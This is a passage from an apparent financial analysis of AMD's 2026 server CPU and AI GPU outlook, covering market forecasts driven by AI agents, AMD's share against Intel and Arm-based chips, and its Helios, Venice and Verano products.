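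Su gave no dollar amounts, but other AMD statements allow a rough split. McNamara's estimate of $30 billion in extra CPU demand from AI left about $30 billion of the November forecast for everything else. At the June conference, Hu cited outside estimates of $25 billion to $30 billion for the traditional market in 2025, according to AMD. If $25 billion grows 12% a year, it reaches $44 billion in 2030. The table also uses Hu's estimate that agents would make up more than half of the total.

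| 2030 market | November 2025 forecast | May 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose CPUs | about $30 billion | about $44 billion |
| Head nodes and agents | about $30 billion | about $76 billion |
| of which agents | – | more than $60 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | $120 billion |

On these figures, almost a quarter of the increase came from ordinary servers. Hu said this was because agents also create work for older systems, for example by searching a company's databases far more often than its employees do. AMD had expected this part of the market to grow by only a few percent a year.

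Without the agent category, the May forecast falls to less than $60 billion, roughly the November total. The market could be smaller still if agents fall short of expectations, since some of the growth in ordinary servers also depends on them.

AMD's July chart shows the same three categories without amounts. If the general-purpose market still reaches $44 billion, the other two categories would have to total $176 billion, almost six times what AMD expected from AI in November.

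Outsiders can't easily check how much of the demand comes from agents, because AMD sold the same Turin chips for all three purposes and a cloud company can move a server from one kind of work to another. AMD plans different versions of Venice for each purpose, so its sales may eventually make the split clearer.

### How many agents and CPUs the forecasts imply

The May forecast implied at least $60 billion of CPUs for agents in 2030. At the $10,000 used earlier for a 192-core chip, that would buy 6 million CPUs with about 1.15 billion cores. *Beyond Energy* reserved 0.75 of a core for each cloud agent. The CPUs bought in 2030 could therefore run about 1.5 billion agents at once, in addition to those on older servers.

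The size of that number is the best reason to doubt the forecast. Su's own example of rapid adoption is far smaller. She told analysts in November 2026 that more than 10 million people had activated Meta's personal agent, Muse, within six weeks, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Even if all 10 million agents ran at once, they would need only about 39,000 of these CPUs, costing $390 million.

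Still, the number of agents needn't match the number of people. A programmer can have dozens working at once, and businesses can leave agents running all day. Some tasks also need several times as much CPU as the *Beyond Energy* figure, and cloud companies keep spare capacity for busy periods. At three cores per agent, as in document search, the same purchases would support about 380 million agents. That is a lot, but it seems possible by 2030 if businesses use agents for routine work.

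The next table compares the forecasts with the number of GPUs. It uses Bank of America's May forecast of $1.2 trillion for accelerators in 2030, AMD's July forecast of $1.4 trillion, and a price of $30,000 per GPU. It leaves out the $44 billion of general-purpose CPUs.

| | Spending on CPUs for AI | Ratio if a CPU costs $10,000 | Ratio if a CPU costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May forecast | $76 billion | about 1:5 | about 1:2 |
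| July forecast | $176 billion | about 1:3 | about 1:1 |

At $10,000 per CPU, the spending in the May forecast would cover little more than head nodes at the old CPU-to-GPU ratios of 1:4 to 1:8. That would leave almost no money for agents, so AMD was probably assuming a lower average price. Arya said at the June conference that suppliers of Arm-based CPUs were talking about average prices of $3,000 to $5,000, well above what AMD was getting. At $4,000, the May forecast implies one CPU for every two GPUs, and only the July forecast reaches the 1:1 ratio Su had mentioned.

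These ratios are probably a little low, because AMD's $1.4 trillion covers complete AI systems as well as accelerators (S&P Global, 2026) and so would buy fewer than 47 million GPUs. But if CPU prices are near $4,000, the July forecast already implies about as many CPUs as GPUs, and the studies of coding agents don't support that ratio.

### Customer forecasts during a shortage

AMD based its May estimate on customers' forecasts and its own analysis of their workloads. According to AMD, Su said agents had developed largely as the company expected in November, but much faster. Hu later said the change came in the first three months of 2026, when large businesses began adopting agents and OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue rose quickly.

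Asking customers about their plans is sensible because they know them best, but in a shortage they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 CPUs and expects its supplier to deliver only 70% of whatever it orders. It can order 143,000 and get what it needs. It can also place the same order with both AMD and Intel, then cancel one order when the other arrives. Either way, AMD would count demand that disappears as soon as chips are easy to get.

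Forecasts for later years are even easier to inflate because they cost the customer nothing. Two customers can also count the same demand. An AI company may tell AMD how many CPUs it needs, while the cloud company that rents it servers includes those CPUs in its own forecast.

Arya suggested to Hu and Ramsay that TSMC makes double counting harder, since so many chip designers have to go to the same manufacturer. Ramsay agreed that TSMC was disciplined about adding capacity. This is a useful check on AMD and on Arm-based rivals that use TSMC, but a weak one on their customers, because TSMC sees AMD's orders for chips but not the orders that AMD's customers place with it. TSMC also doesn't see orders for the server CPUs that Intel makes in its own factories.

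AMD's sales since May are better evidence that the demand was real. In August the company forecast that server revenue would grow more than 80% in the second half of 2026, and server revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, according to Kovar. AMD also reported record sell-through to businesses, meaning sales by server makers and dealers to the final buyers. This figure excludes chips that dealers haven't sold, but it also leaves out the large cloud companies, which could be building up stocks of their own.

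Strong sales during a shortage can't rule out double ordering, because the supplier sells everything it makes either way. Any double ordering should become apparent when supply catches up. AMD would be exposed if orders then fell, since it had increased its inventory from about $8 billion at the end of March to $11.5 billion six months later, mainly for data center products.

Exaggerated orders may be a smaller weakness in the 2030 forecast than AMD's reliance on its own assumptions about agents. If customers overstated their needs by 25%, a forecast of $120 billion would fall to $96 billion, still far above the November figure. But the conversations Su described on the May call concerned demand in 2027 and 2028. On the July path the market reaches $94 billion in 2028, so 57% of the $220 billion still has to come in 2029 and 2030. AMD has to rely much more on its own assumptions for those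 years.

### Estimates from outside AMD

By mid-June, Bank of America had more than doubled its original forecast of $80 billion. Arya had mentioned at the June conference that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought the market could reach $200 billion. AMD's forecast exceeded both in July.

| Forecast for 2030 | When | Server CPU market | Yearly growth from $26 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
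| AMD | November 2025 | about $60 billion | 18% |
| Bank of America | before 13 May 2026 | $80 billion | 25% |
| AMD | 5 May 2026 | more than $120 billion | 36% |
| Bank of America | 13 May 2026 | $110 billion | 33% |
| Nvidia's Huang, as quoted by Arya | by 2 June 2026 | up to $200 billion | 50% |
| Bank of America | 12 June 2026 | more than $170 billion | 46% |
| AMD | July 2026 | about $220 billion | 53% |

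The agreement among the forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia also sells server CPUs and bank analysts get much of their information from the companies they cover. The forecasts may also measure different things. When Arya asked Hu why they differed, she replied that AMD didn't know how other companies defined the market. For example, one company could include the CPUs that Nvidia builds into its own racks, while another leaves them out because no other supplier can compete for them.

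AMD's forecast for the same year almost quadrupled between November and July, which is also a reason for caution. Demand clearly grew faster than the company had expected. But after such a large change in eight months, the July figure could easily be wrong by a similar factor in either direction.

In November 2026, AMD kept its market estimate at about $220 billion but raised its forecast for its own server revenue. In August, Su had expected that revenue to grow more than 70% in 2027, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026). In November, she expected it to double.

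That plan doesn't fit the smaller forecasts. AMD doesn't publish its yearly server CPU revenue, but if it had 40% of a $26 billion market in 2025, it sold about $10 billion. Growth of roughly 80% in 2026 and 100% in 2027 would bring that to $37 billion, which is slightly more than the whole market on the November path and almost 80% of it on the May path.

Even on the July path, AMD would need 61% of the market to meet its 2027 target, or 54% if its starting share was 35% instead of 40%. So either AMD expected to pass half of the market within about a year, or it expected the market to grow faster at first than a steady path to $220 billion implies. Meeting the target would mean that the November forecast was far too low. If AMD misses it, the first thing to check will be whether the cause was limited chip supply or weak demand.

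### More chips or higher prices

Unit growth is more dependable than price growth, because prices can fall again when a shortage ends. Su had said that AMD's server CPU growth came mostly from units. In June, Hu said units accounted for two-thirds of the growth in both the first quarter and the second-quarter guidance. At that share, revenue growth of 50% would mean about 33% more chips at prices about 12% higher, and growth of 70% would mean about 47% more chips at prices about 16% higher. StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that both units and average prices rose in the second quarter.

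Prices rose partly because AMD was passing on higher costs and partly because customers were choosing newer chips with more cores. In the first quarter, Turin supplied more than half of AMD's server CPU revenue for the first time. The largest Turin chip has 192 cores, and the largest Venice chip has 256, a third more. If the price also rises by a third, AMD earns more from each chip while the customer pays the same per core.

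If agents shift sales toward chips with the most cores, the average price will rise, but AMD's gross margin may not. Hu said business customers often buy chips with fewer cores, which cost less per chip but much more per core, and that AMD's gross margin on them was very good.

How many more chips the industry must sell by 2030 depends heavily on prices.

| Yearly rise in average price | Units needed for $120 billion | Units needed for $220 billion |
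|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6 times the 2025 number | 8.5 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 5.3 times |
| 15% | 2.3 times | 4.2 times |

If prices keep rising 15% a year, the industry can reach $120 billion with unit growth of about 18% a year. AMD's unit sales have recently grown much faster than that, so the May forecast doesn't look extreme by that standard. The July forecast would require unit growth of 33% a year for five years. AMD grew that fast in early 2026, but it was also taking sales from Intel, and the industry as a whole can't grow that way.

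### What limited supply

AMD said throughout 2026 that it could have sold more CPUs if it had been able to make more. The first constraint was wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which TSMC makes many chips at once. Hu said TSMC starts work on the wafers six to nine months before AMD sells the chips. For chips sold in the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had to start between roughly July and December 2025, when AMD was still expecting a $60 billion market or hadn't yet published that forecast. AMD could hardly increase supply within a few weeks when demand jumped in early 2026.

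Ramsay said capacity was especially tight for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, one of its most advanced. He added that investors had underestimated how much capacity AMD had already requested for 2026 and 2027. The main part of the Venice CPU moves to the newer 2-nanometer process, but AMD's MI455X GPU uses both processes. AMD could therefore have to divide a limited supply of wafers between CPUs and GPUs as sales of both increase.

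Each EPYC processor contains several small chips, which a factory must also package by mounting them on a substrate, a base that connects them to each other and to the rest of the server. In November, Su said AMD was working to increase its supply of substrates and advanced packaging, along with wafers and memory. A shortage of any one of these can delay the whole processor or server.

Memory shortages can limit CPU sales even when the CPUs themselves are available. Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a small American server builder, said AMD's processors were easy to get but 32-gigabyte memory modules had become scarce, according to Arab 48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026). Finding a replacement part for a customer in India took him about ten days. His experience doesn't represent that of the cloud companies, which buy different chips in far larger quantities.

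Supply improved during the year, which Su gave as one reason for raising the server forecast in August. In November, she again linked higher expectations for 2027 partly to additional supply. Weak PC sales may also free up supply. AMD expects the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, and it can redirect some of the supplies for PC chips to data center products.

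Demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Su. While that lasts, AMD's server sales depend mainly on how many chips it can get, and customers have little reason to cancel orders.

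## Whether AMD had overtaken Intel and could keep gaining

AMD aims for more than half of server CPU revenue, so its plan depends on taking sales from rivals as well as on a growing market. In the first quarter of 2026, its Data Center segment took in $5.8 billion, compared with $5.1 billion for the Data Center and AI unit (DCAI) of Intel, its main rival. However, the two units don't sell the same products. *AMD overtakes Intel in data center revenue* (Liang, 2026) also wrongly described this as the first time AMD's data center revenue had exceeded Intel's.

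### Data center revenue since 2024

As mentioned earlier, AMD had already passed Intel in 2024, with $3.5 billion against $3.3 billion in the third quarter, according to TechSpot (2024).

In early 2025, Intel split up its Network and Edge Group and moved the parts into DCAI and its PC division, which changed what DCAI's revenue includes (Hartware, 2025). Converge Digest (2025) reports DCAI revenue of $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, down 1% from a year earlier. Under the new definition, DCAI's revenue must have been about $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2024, well above AMD's total.

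The table uses Intel's new definition throughout. The amounts marked "about" come from later growth rates.

| Quarter | AMD Data Center | Intel DCAI | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $3.5 billion | about $4.2 billion | Intel |
| Q4 2024 | $3.9 billion | about $4.3 billion | Intel |
| Q1 2025 | $3.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Intel |
| Q2 2025 | $3.2 billion | $3.9 billion | Intel |
| Q3 2025 | $4.3 billion | $4.1 billion | AMD |
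| Q4 2025 | $5.4 billion | $4.7 billion | AMD |
| Q1 2026 | $5.8 billion | $5.1 billion | AMD |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | about $6.3 billion | AMD |
| Q3 2026 | $8.5 billion | $7.3 billion | AMD |

AMD first passed Intel in 2024 under the old definition and in the third quarter of 2025 under the new one. Neither date supports the claim about the first quarter of 2026, although AMD has stayed ahead since then.

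AMD was also about to pass Intel in total revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's revenue was $16.5 billion and AMD's was about $13.3 billion. But Intel expected only $15 billion to $16 billion in the fourth quarter because PC sales were falling, and AMD's entire forecast range was higher, according to TechRadar's *Intel claims CPU top spot* (2026).

### Intel's first quarter

Intel was recovering too. Intel (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $13.6 billion, up 7% from a year earlier, with 22% growth in its Data Center and AI (DCAI) segment. The company lost $3.7 billion under standard accounting rules, mainly because of $4.1 billion in restructuring and other charges. On an adjusted basis, it earned $0.29 a share, after forecasting that it would break even.

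Intel's DCAI earned an operating profit of $1.5 billion, or 31% of its revenue, compared with 28% for AMD's Data Center segment. However, Intel reports its factories as a separate business, which lost $2.4 billion in the quarter. DCAI would look less profitable if its results included part of that loss.

Zinsner said in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that revenue would have been "meaningfully higher" if supply had kept up with demand. Intel had also raised prices and would first get the full benefit in the second quarter.

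### Server CPUs alone

AMD's data center revenue includes its Instinct GPUs, and Intel has no comparable GPU business. Intel's data center segment, DCAI, doesn't sell only CPUs either, since it also designs custom chips for customers. Intel said revenue from these chips had nearly doubled in the year to the first quarter. According to *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (Schilling, 2026), it more than doubled in the year to the third quarter.

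Counting only x86 server CPUs, Mercury Research estimated that AMD had 46.2% of revenue and 33.2% of units in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026). Intel's revenue from these CPUs was therefore still about 16% higher than AMD's.

Mercury's market-share figures also give a rough upper limit on AMD's CPU sales. If all of the $5.05 billion in revenue at Intel's DCAI had come from server CPUs, AMD's server CPU revenue would have been $4.3 billion. The actual figure was probably lower, because DCAI's total includes custom chips. At least $1.4 billion of AMD's $5.8 billion must therefore have come from GPUs and other products. That is about twice AMD's lead over Intel, so AMD was ahead only because of these products.

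The next table adds other quarters. Its last column compares EPYC only with Xeon SP, Intel's main line of server CPUs, and leaves out Intel's smaller server chips.

| Quarter | AMD's share of revenue | AMD's share of units | EPYC's share of units against Xeon SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 39.5% | 27.2% | – |
| Q2 2025 | 41.0% | 27.3% | 37.2% |
| Q3 2025 | – | 27.8% | about 37% |
| Q4 2025 | 41.3% | 28.8% | – |
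| Q1 2026 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| Q2 2026 | – | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| Q3 2026 | – | 35.5% | 46.8% |

Martin's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* (2026) gives those for the third. The "overall" share in the second title combines PCs and servers. In the third quarter, Intel regained some desktop PC sales but lost another percentage point of share in servers.

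### What the gap between revenue and units means

If AMD sold 33.2% of the chips for 46.2% of the revenue and Intel sold the rest, AMD's average price was (46.2 ÷ 33.2) ÷ (53.8 ÷ 66.8) = 1.73 times Intel's. By the same calculation, the ratio was 1.75 a year earlier. AMD's share of revenue therefore rose because it sold a larger share of the chips, not because its prices rose relative to Intel's.

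HotHardware quotes Mercury as saying that Intel's server shipments were roughly flat over the year. If so, AMD must have sold about 33% more server CPUs than a year earlier for its share to rise from 27.2% to 33.2%. That matches Hu's statement that higher unit sales accounted for two-thirds of AMD's growth in server CPU revenue.

Tom's Hardware attributes AMD's higher average price to its expensive chips with many cores. That explains part of the difference, but the two companies also count server CPUs differently. Intel includes cheaper CPUs for networking and storage equipment in its server business. AMD sells similar chips but doesn't count them as server CPUs, according to Martin.

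Comparing the two measures of unit share shows that more than a third of the Intel chips in Mercury's first-quarter count weren't Xeon SPs. If those chips sold for a quarter of the price of a Xeon SP, AMD's average price would be only 27% above that of a Xeon SP, compared with 73% above Intel's overall average. AMD would also have about 49% of the combined revenue from EPYC and Xeon SP, which would mean it had almost caught up with Intel in the main server CPU business by March 2026.

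AMD can have a higher average price than Intel without charging more for a similar chip. In late 2024, TechSpot listed AMD's largest server CPU at $14,813 for 192 cores, or $77 a core, and Intel's at $17,800 for 128 cores, or $139 a core. AMD's cores in that model were a smaller, slower type, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in value. Still, AMD probably had room to raise prices without becoming the more expensive choice.

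### How much AMD owed to Intel's shortage

AMD gained share quickly while Intel couldn't make enough chips. *AMD Server CPU Revenue Share Hits Record 46.2% as Intel Faces Pressure* (Munene, 2026) reports that Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI described "acute server CPU supply constraints" at Intel. Some customers may have bought EPYC simply because they couldn't get Xeon, and they could switch back.

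The third quarter offers some support for this. EPYC gained only 0.4 percentage points of unit share against Xeon SP, after gaining an average of about three points a quarter over the previous three quarters. Intel seems to have shipped many more Xeon SPs in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. But one quarter isn't much evidence, and AMD was short of chips too. When both companies sell everything they can make, changes in market share depend mostly on which one can increase production faster.

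AMD's longer record is better evidence that customers like its products. It had been gaining share since 2017, long before AI agents caused a rush for CPUs, and a temporary shortage at Intel can't explain those earlier gains.

Even in the third quarter of 2026, AMD supplied most of the growth in server CPU shipments, which rose about 20% from a year earlier. That increase and the two companies' market shares suggest that AMD sold about 53% more chips and Intel only 7% more, so AMD supplied about three-quarters of the additional chips.

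Yet DCAI's revenue rose 78% in that year, to $7.318 billion, according to Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026). Custom chips can explain only some of the difference between 7% and 78%, and most of it must have come from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive CPUs. Tom's Hardware puts total server CPU shipments for the quarter at 8.13 million. Based on that total, DCAI's revenue per server CPU rose from about $840 to about $1,400 in a year. DCAI's operating margin rose from 23.4% to 41.5%.

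Intel's higher prices probably kept AMD's revenue share from growing as quickly as its unit share. AMD had about 41% of revenue in both the second and fourth quarters of 2025, according to Mercury, so 41% is a reasonable guess for the third. AMD's server revenue more than doubled over the following year. The table shows what AMD's share would have been at different rates of AMD revenue growth if Intel's server CPU revenue grew 78%, as DCAI's total revenue did.

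| Growth in AMD's server CPU revenue | AMD's share in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 120% | 46% |
| 156% | 50% |

If custom chips grew faster than Intel's CPUs, AMD's share was a little higher than this. But AMD almost certainly hadn't reached half of x86 server revenue by September, and its revenue share may not have risen since March. Although AMD's data center revenue grew 97%, it wasn't gaining rapidly on Intel, which was growing nearly as fast.

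While the shortage lasted, Intel's price increases still helped AMD by leaving it room to raise its own. The danger for AMD was that Intel, with a 41.5% margin, could afford large price cuts to win back customers once it had chips to spare.

### Intel's attempt to catch up

Intel (2026) said in October that its immediate priority was making more Xeons, and that it had raised $23 billion by selling new shares. Because it has its own factories, it also depends less than AMD on TSMC's limited capacity. Mercury thinks Intel used capacity freed by low notebook demand to make more desktop chips. Intel might be able to do something similar for servers, although not every production line can make both PC and server chips.

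By July, Intel had signed ten long-term CPU supply agreements, including one with Google, according to Martin. In October it announced plans for a similar multiyear collaboration with Oracle. Most of AMD's contracts don't commit customers to minimum purchases. If Intel's do, Intel will keep those sales even after AMD has more chips to offer.

Intel's products may hold it back more than its supply does. UBS analysts thought that a future Xeon generation, Coral Rapids, could make Intel more competitive, but that AMD and Arm-based chips were stronger in high-end CPUs for AI. Intel has had some success there too. Nvidia chose Xeon 6 as the head-node CPU for its DGX Rubin NVL8, an AI system that will probably sell in large numbers because Nvidia dominates AI accelerators.

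### Arm took more from Intel than AMD did

Mercury's market-share figures leave out CPUs based on Arm's technology. Cloud companies design many of these for their own data centers, and Amazon has done so for years. A company that designs its own chip still has to pay a manufacturer such as TSMC, but it avoids paying AMD's or Intel's profit margin. The chip also has to suit only the company's own programs.

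UBS estimated that Arm's share of server CPU units rose from 11.5% to 17.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Munene. Dividing the remaining share according to Mercury's x86 shares gives these totals.

| | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 64% | 55% | down 9 points |
| AMD | 24% | 27% | up 3 points |
| Arm-based CPUs | 12% | 18% | up 6 points |

On these estimates, Arm-based chips gained the most from Intel's decline, adding about twice as much share as AMD did. Figures for x86 alone leave out Arm's gains and make AMD's target seem closer than it is. If Arm-based CPUs had the same average price as x86 ones, AMD's 46.2% of x86 revenue was about 38% of revenue in the whole market.

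Arm looks even stronger when measured by server revenue. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*, reported that servers without x86 CPUs made up 47.9% of server revenue in the first quarter. This widely quoted figure is a poor guide to CPU sales because it counts the price of the whole server, including its GPUs. Nvidia's most expensive AI systems use its own Arm-based CPUs, so a CPU worth a few thousand dollars can add hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment to the non-x86 total. The figure does suggest that AMD can't sell head-node CPUs for a large part of the most expensive AI equipment.

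Nvidia's newest CPU, Vera, continues this strategy. It is the CPU in the Vera Rubin rack, the main competitor of AMD's Helios, so AMD loses some CPU sales as well as GPU sales whenever a customer chooses Vera Rubin over Helios. Nvidia could take more sales from AMD by selling Vera for servers without GPUs, where AMD hopes to run agents' tools. Nvidia already has close relationships with nearly every large buyer of AI equipment. Qualcomm also plans to return to server CPUs, but Martin reported that it had not confirmed a launch date.

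UBS expected Arm-based chips to make up 40% to 45% of server CPU units by 2030. The effect on AMD depends on the price of the Arm chips. The table uses the middle of that range, 42.5%, and shows what share of x86 revenue AMD would need in order to have half of all server CPU revenue.

| Average price of Arm-based CPUs | Arm's share of revenue | Share of x86 revenue AMD needs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the x86 average | 27% | 68% |
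| Equal to the x86 average | 42.5% | 87% |
| Twice the x86 average | 60% | impossible |

The last row is plausible. Arya said Arm suppliers were discussing prices of $3,000 to $5,000 for a CPU, while the average x86 server CPU probably sold for less than $2,000 in the third quarter of 2026. But chips that cloud companies design for themselves should cost them less than that, and x86 prices were rising quickly.

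If UBS is right about Arm, AMD is very unlikely to win half of the whole market by 2030. It could still win half of the x86 market, but that would be a smaller achievement than Su's target suggests. The UBS forecast is only one bank's estimate, and it requires Arm's share to more than double in under five years. However, Arm's share grew by half in the last year UBS measured.

### Su's answer about many kinds of CPU

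On the May call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked Su how confident she was of passing 50%, given that Intel's supply was improving and Arm was gaining momentum. She answered that customers need many kinds of CPU and, according to AMD, listed versions designed for high throughput, low power, low cost and AI infrastructure. Stock Market Nerd (2026) quotes AMD as describing Arm-based CPUs as "more like point solutions", meaning products that suit one job.

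AMD's sales partly support her. Cloud and business sales both more than doubled in the third quarter, so AMD wasn't relying on one type of customer. Cloud companies offered more than 1,600 types of EPYC-based virtual servers for rent in the first quarter, nearly 50% more than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design Arm-based CPUs but were also expanding their use of EPYC, according to ITPro's *AMD CEO Lisa Su hails ‘excellent quarter’* (2026). Cloud companies have to offer x86 servers because many customers have software written for x86 and don't want to convert it.

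AMD was also winning specialized work. In November, Su said several of the largest AI developers had chosen EPYC for major head-node deployments, Kovar reported. Meta will be a lead customer for both Venice and Verano.

But a large company that needs many kinds of CPU can get them from different sources. Amazon can use its own chip for the jobs it understands best, buy EPYC for customers who want x86, and use Nvidia's CPUs in Nvidia's racks. Su's argument for a broad portfolio is more convincing for smaller businesses, which can't design their own chips and prefer to deal with fewer suppliers.

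The argument is also weaker for the part of the market that AMD expects to grow most. Ordinary businesses run thousands of programs, many of them old, but AI agents mostly run in the data centers of a few huge companies, which write much of their own software and can adapt it to Arm. If agents make up more than half of the market in 2030, as Hu expected, a few buyers with good reasons to design their own chips will control a large part of the demand. AMD's decision to build Verano specifically for AI suggests that it also sees a need for specialized chips.

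AMD's broad range of CPUs gives it little advantage over Intel, which also sells CPUs for everything from storage equipment to AI systems. AMD has to compete with Intel on performance, price and supply.

### What AMD needs to reach half

AMD forecasts that its server revenue will double in 2027. If it starts from 45% of x86 server revenue and meets that forecast, it will pass the 50% target unless Intel's sales grow by more than about 64%. Intel's data center revenue was growing faster than that in late 2026, but much of that growth came from price increases that will be hard to repeat. AMD therefore has a good chance of passing half of x86 server revenue in 2027 if it meets its forecast.

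Passing half of the whole market is much harder. If Arm-based CPUs have 20% of total revenue in 2027, AMD would need 62.5% of x86 revenue to reach half. Doubling its sales would achieve that only if Intel's sales fell slightly. Intel's sales could fall if AMD's new chips were much better and the shortage ended, but Intel still could not meet demand for Xeon in October 2026.

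## Whether Helios, Venice and Verano would arrive as promised

On 6 May investors were paying for products that AMD had not yet begun to sell. In the 2029 calculation above, an AMD share was worth $466 if every premise held and $277 if GPU sales fell far short. Most of the GPU sales had to come from the MI450 series.

AMD's CPU forecast was safer than its GPU forecast because customers already wanted more Turin and Genoa chips than AMD could supply. A few months' delay to Venice, the next generation of CPUs, would have cost AMD little in 2026. A similar delay to Helios, the rack that holds the new GPUs, would have pushed back the largest part of the profit that investors expected.

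### What is in a Helios rack

Helios holds 18 Venice CPUs and 72 MI455X GPUs, the main model in the MI450 series. AMD divides them among 18 trays with four GPUs each, according to ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026).

The GPUs have 31 terabytes of HBM4 in total, or about 430 gigabytes each. HBM4 is a very fast kind of memory that sits right beside the GPU. The amount of memory limits how large a model the rack can run and how many users' conversations it can keep ready. Speed matters too, because a GPU has to read much of the model from memory each time it produces another piece of text. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) gives a speed of 23.3 terabytes a second per GPU, so each GPU can read its entire memory about 54 times a second.

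The links between GPUs have a total capacity of 260 terabytes a second, or 3.6 per GPU, less than a sixth of the speed of the GPU's own memory. A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange partial results at every step, and slow links leave them idle until data arrives. AMD sends this traffic over a form of Ethernet, the common networking standard, so customers can choose among suppliers. The server maker HPE, for example, planned to use a switch that its Juniper business designed with the chip company Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026).

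Selling whole racks has a technical advantage. A buyer that connected 72 GPUs itself would have to make the chips, switches, cooling and software work together, and any mistake would leave very expensive GPUs idle. AMD also had a commercial reason to sell racks. The analyst Bob O'Donnell argued in *AMD's Helios rack is finally shipping* that Nvidia has taught buyers to expect complete racks, and that AMD was at a real disadvantage without one.

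A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*. That is $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the rack.

AMD's plans for 2027 give a rough idea of how much power each rack needs. In September the company expected GPU sales in the low $40 billions for that year, and in November an analyst put its customers' planned deployments at about 3 gigawatts. If AMD received the full price of each rack, $42 billion would pay for about 8,000 racks, or 22 a day, and 3 gigawatts would come to 375 kilowatts per rack. The rack itself almost certainly draws less, because a data center's capacity also has to cover cooling and other equipment. AMD also earns less than the full price when a company such as HPE sells the rack, so the same AMD revenue would mean more racks and less power for each.

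The sources disagree about how many cores each Helios CPU has. Mujtaba lists 256, while ITPro lists 96 fast ones. The lower figure seems more likely, because a head node benefits more from fast cores than from many cores. At 96 cores per CPU, the rack has 24 cores per GPU, which leaves little capacity for running agents' tools.

AMD sells a separate rack, Helion, for that work. It contains up to 144 Venice CPUs and no GPUs, Kovar reported. Adding one Helion rack to two Helios racks could provide one CPU for every GPU, with 36 CPUs left over.

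### Helios against Nvidia's rack

Nvidia's rack of the same generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs but twice as many CPUs as Helios. AMD says Helios has 15% more computing power, 50% more memory and 50% more bandwidth to other racks. The Nvidia figures in the table are calculated from those percentages.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 18 | 36 |
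| Peak computing power | 2,880 petaflops | about 2,500 petaflops |
| GPU memory | 31 TB | about 21 TB |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, measured here using very short, imprecise numbers that suit AI. Peak figures assume that every part of the GPU is always busy, which never happens in practice, so a 15% lead could easily disappear. The memory advantage is more dependable because a customer can use all of it. However, memory was scarce and expensive in 2026, and AMD has since added a cheaper option, the MI450X. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reported in November that this new GPU has less memory but keeps the rack's throughput.

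All of these comparisons come from AMD, and O'Donnell pointed out in the summer that independent benchmarks had not yet tested them. In November Su said customers were seeing very strong performance from their first racks, but she is not a neutral source either.

Software may matter more than a 15% difference in speed. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software for almost two decades, and moving them to AMD's equivalent, ROCm, takes work. AI agents could reduce that work. At AMD's July event, Anthropic described how an engineer left its model Claude to adapt and tune software for an older AMD GPU over a weekend, and on Monday found the software running and still improving. This is encouraging for AMD, but one demonstration isn't enough to tell how well the method works for a whole company's software. Anthropic also had a financial reason to praise AMD, which had just agreed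 to invest up to $5 billion in it.

AMD lacked racks that give a single user the fastest possible answer. On the May call, Arcuri said a competitor had estimated this segment at more than 20% of the market. Su replied that GPUs would still do the vast majority of AI work. By November AMD had nevertheless arranged for the chip company Cerebras to place its racks beside Helios and agreed to buy Taalas, which designs chips for fast inference.

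### Venice and Verano

Venice is the sixth generation of EPYC. It uses AMD's new core design, Zen 6, and TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which fits more circuits into the same area and uses less electricity for the same work. The largest version has 256 cores.

In May, Su said Venice would deliver "substantially higher performance" per socket and per watt than competing x86 chips. She also claimed more than twice the throughput per socket of leading Arm-based chips for AI. A socket holds one CPU, so per-socket comparisons favor chips with the most cores, though they are useful to customers who want the most work from each server. Su didn't name the rival chips or the test programs, and nobody outside AMD and its partners could buy a Venice chip to check her claims.

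In July AMD claimed more specifically that its new cores were 20% faster than those in Nvidia's Vera CPU. That is a fairer comparison of the core designs, and a much smaller lead. The speed of each core matters more to customers whose agents need quick answers, while throughput per socket matters more to those who want to run as many agents as possible on each server.

Verano, AMD's first EPYC chip designed specifically for AI infrastructure, has a less clear shipping date than Venice. AMD had placed it in 2027 on earlier roadmaps. On the May call, Su described it as part of the Venice family, and AMD listed both as sixth-generation chips that Meta would be among the first to use. This could suggest that they would arrive together, but Su gave a date only for Venice, and the shipments AMD reported in November were of Venice. So 2027 remains the best estimate for Verano, and investors had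 no good reason to expect sales from it in 2026.

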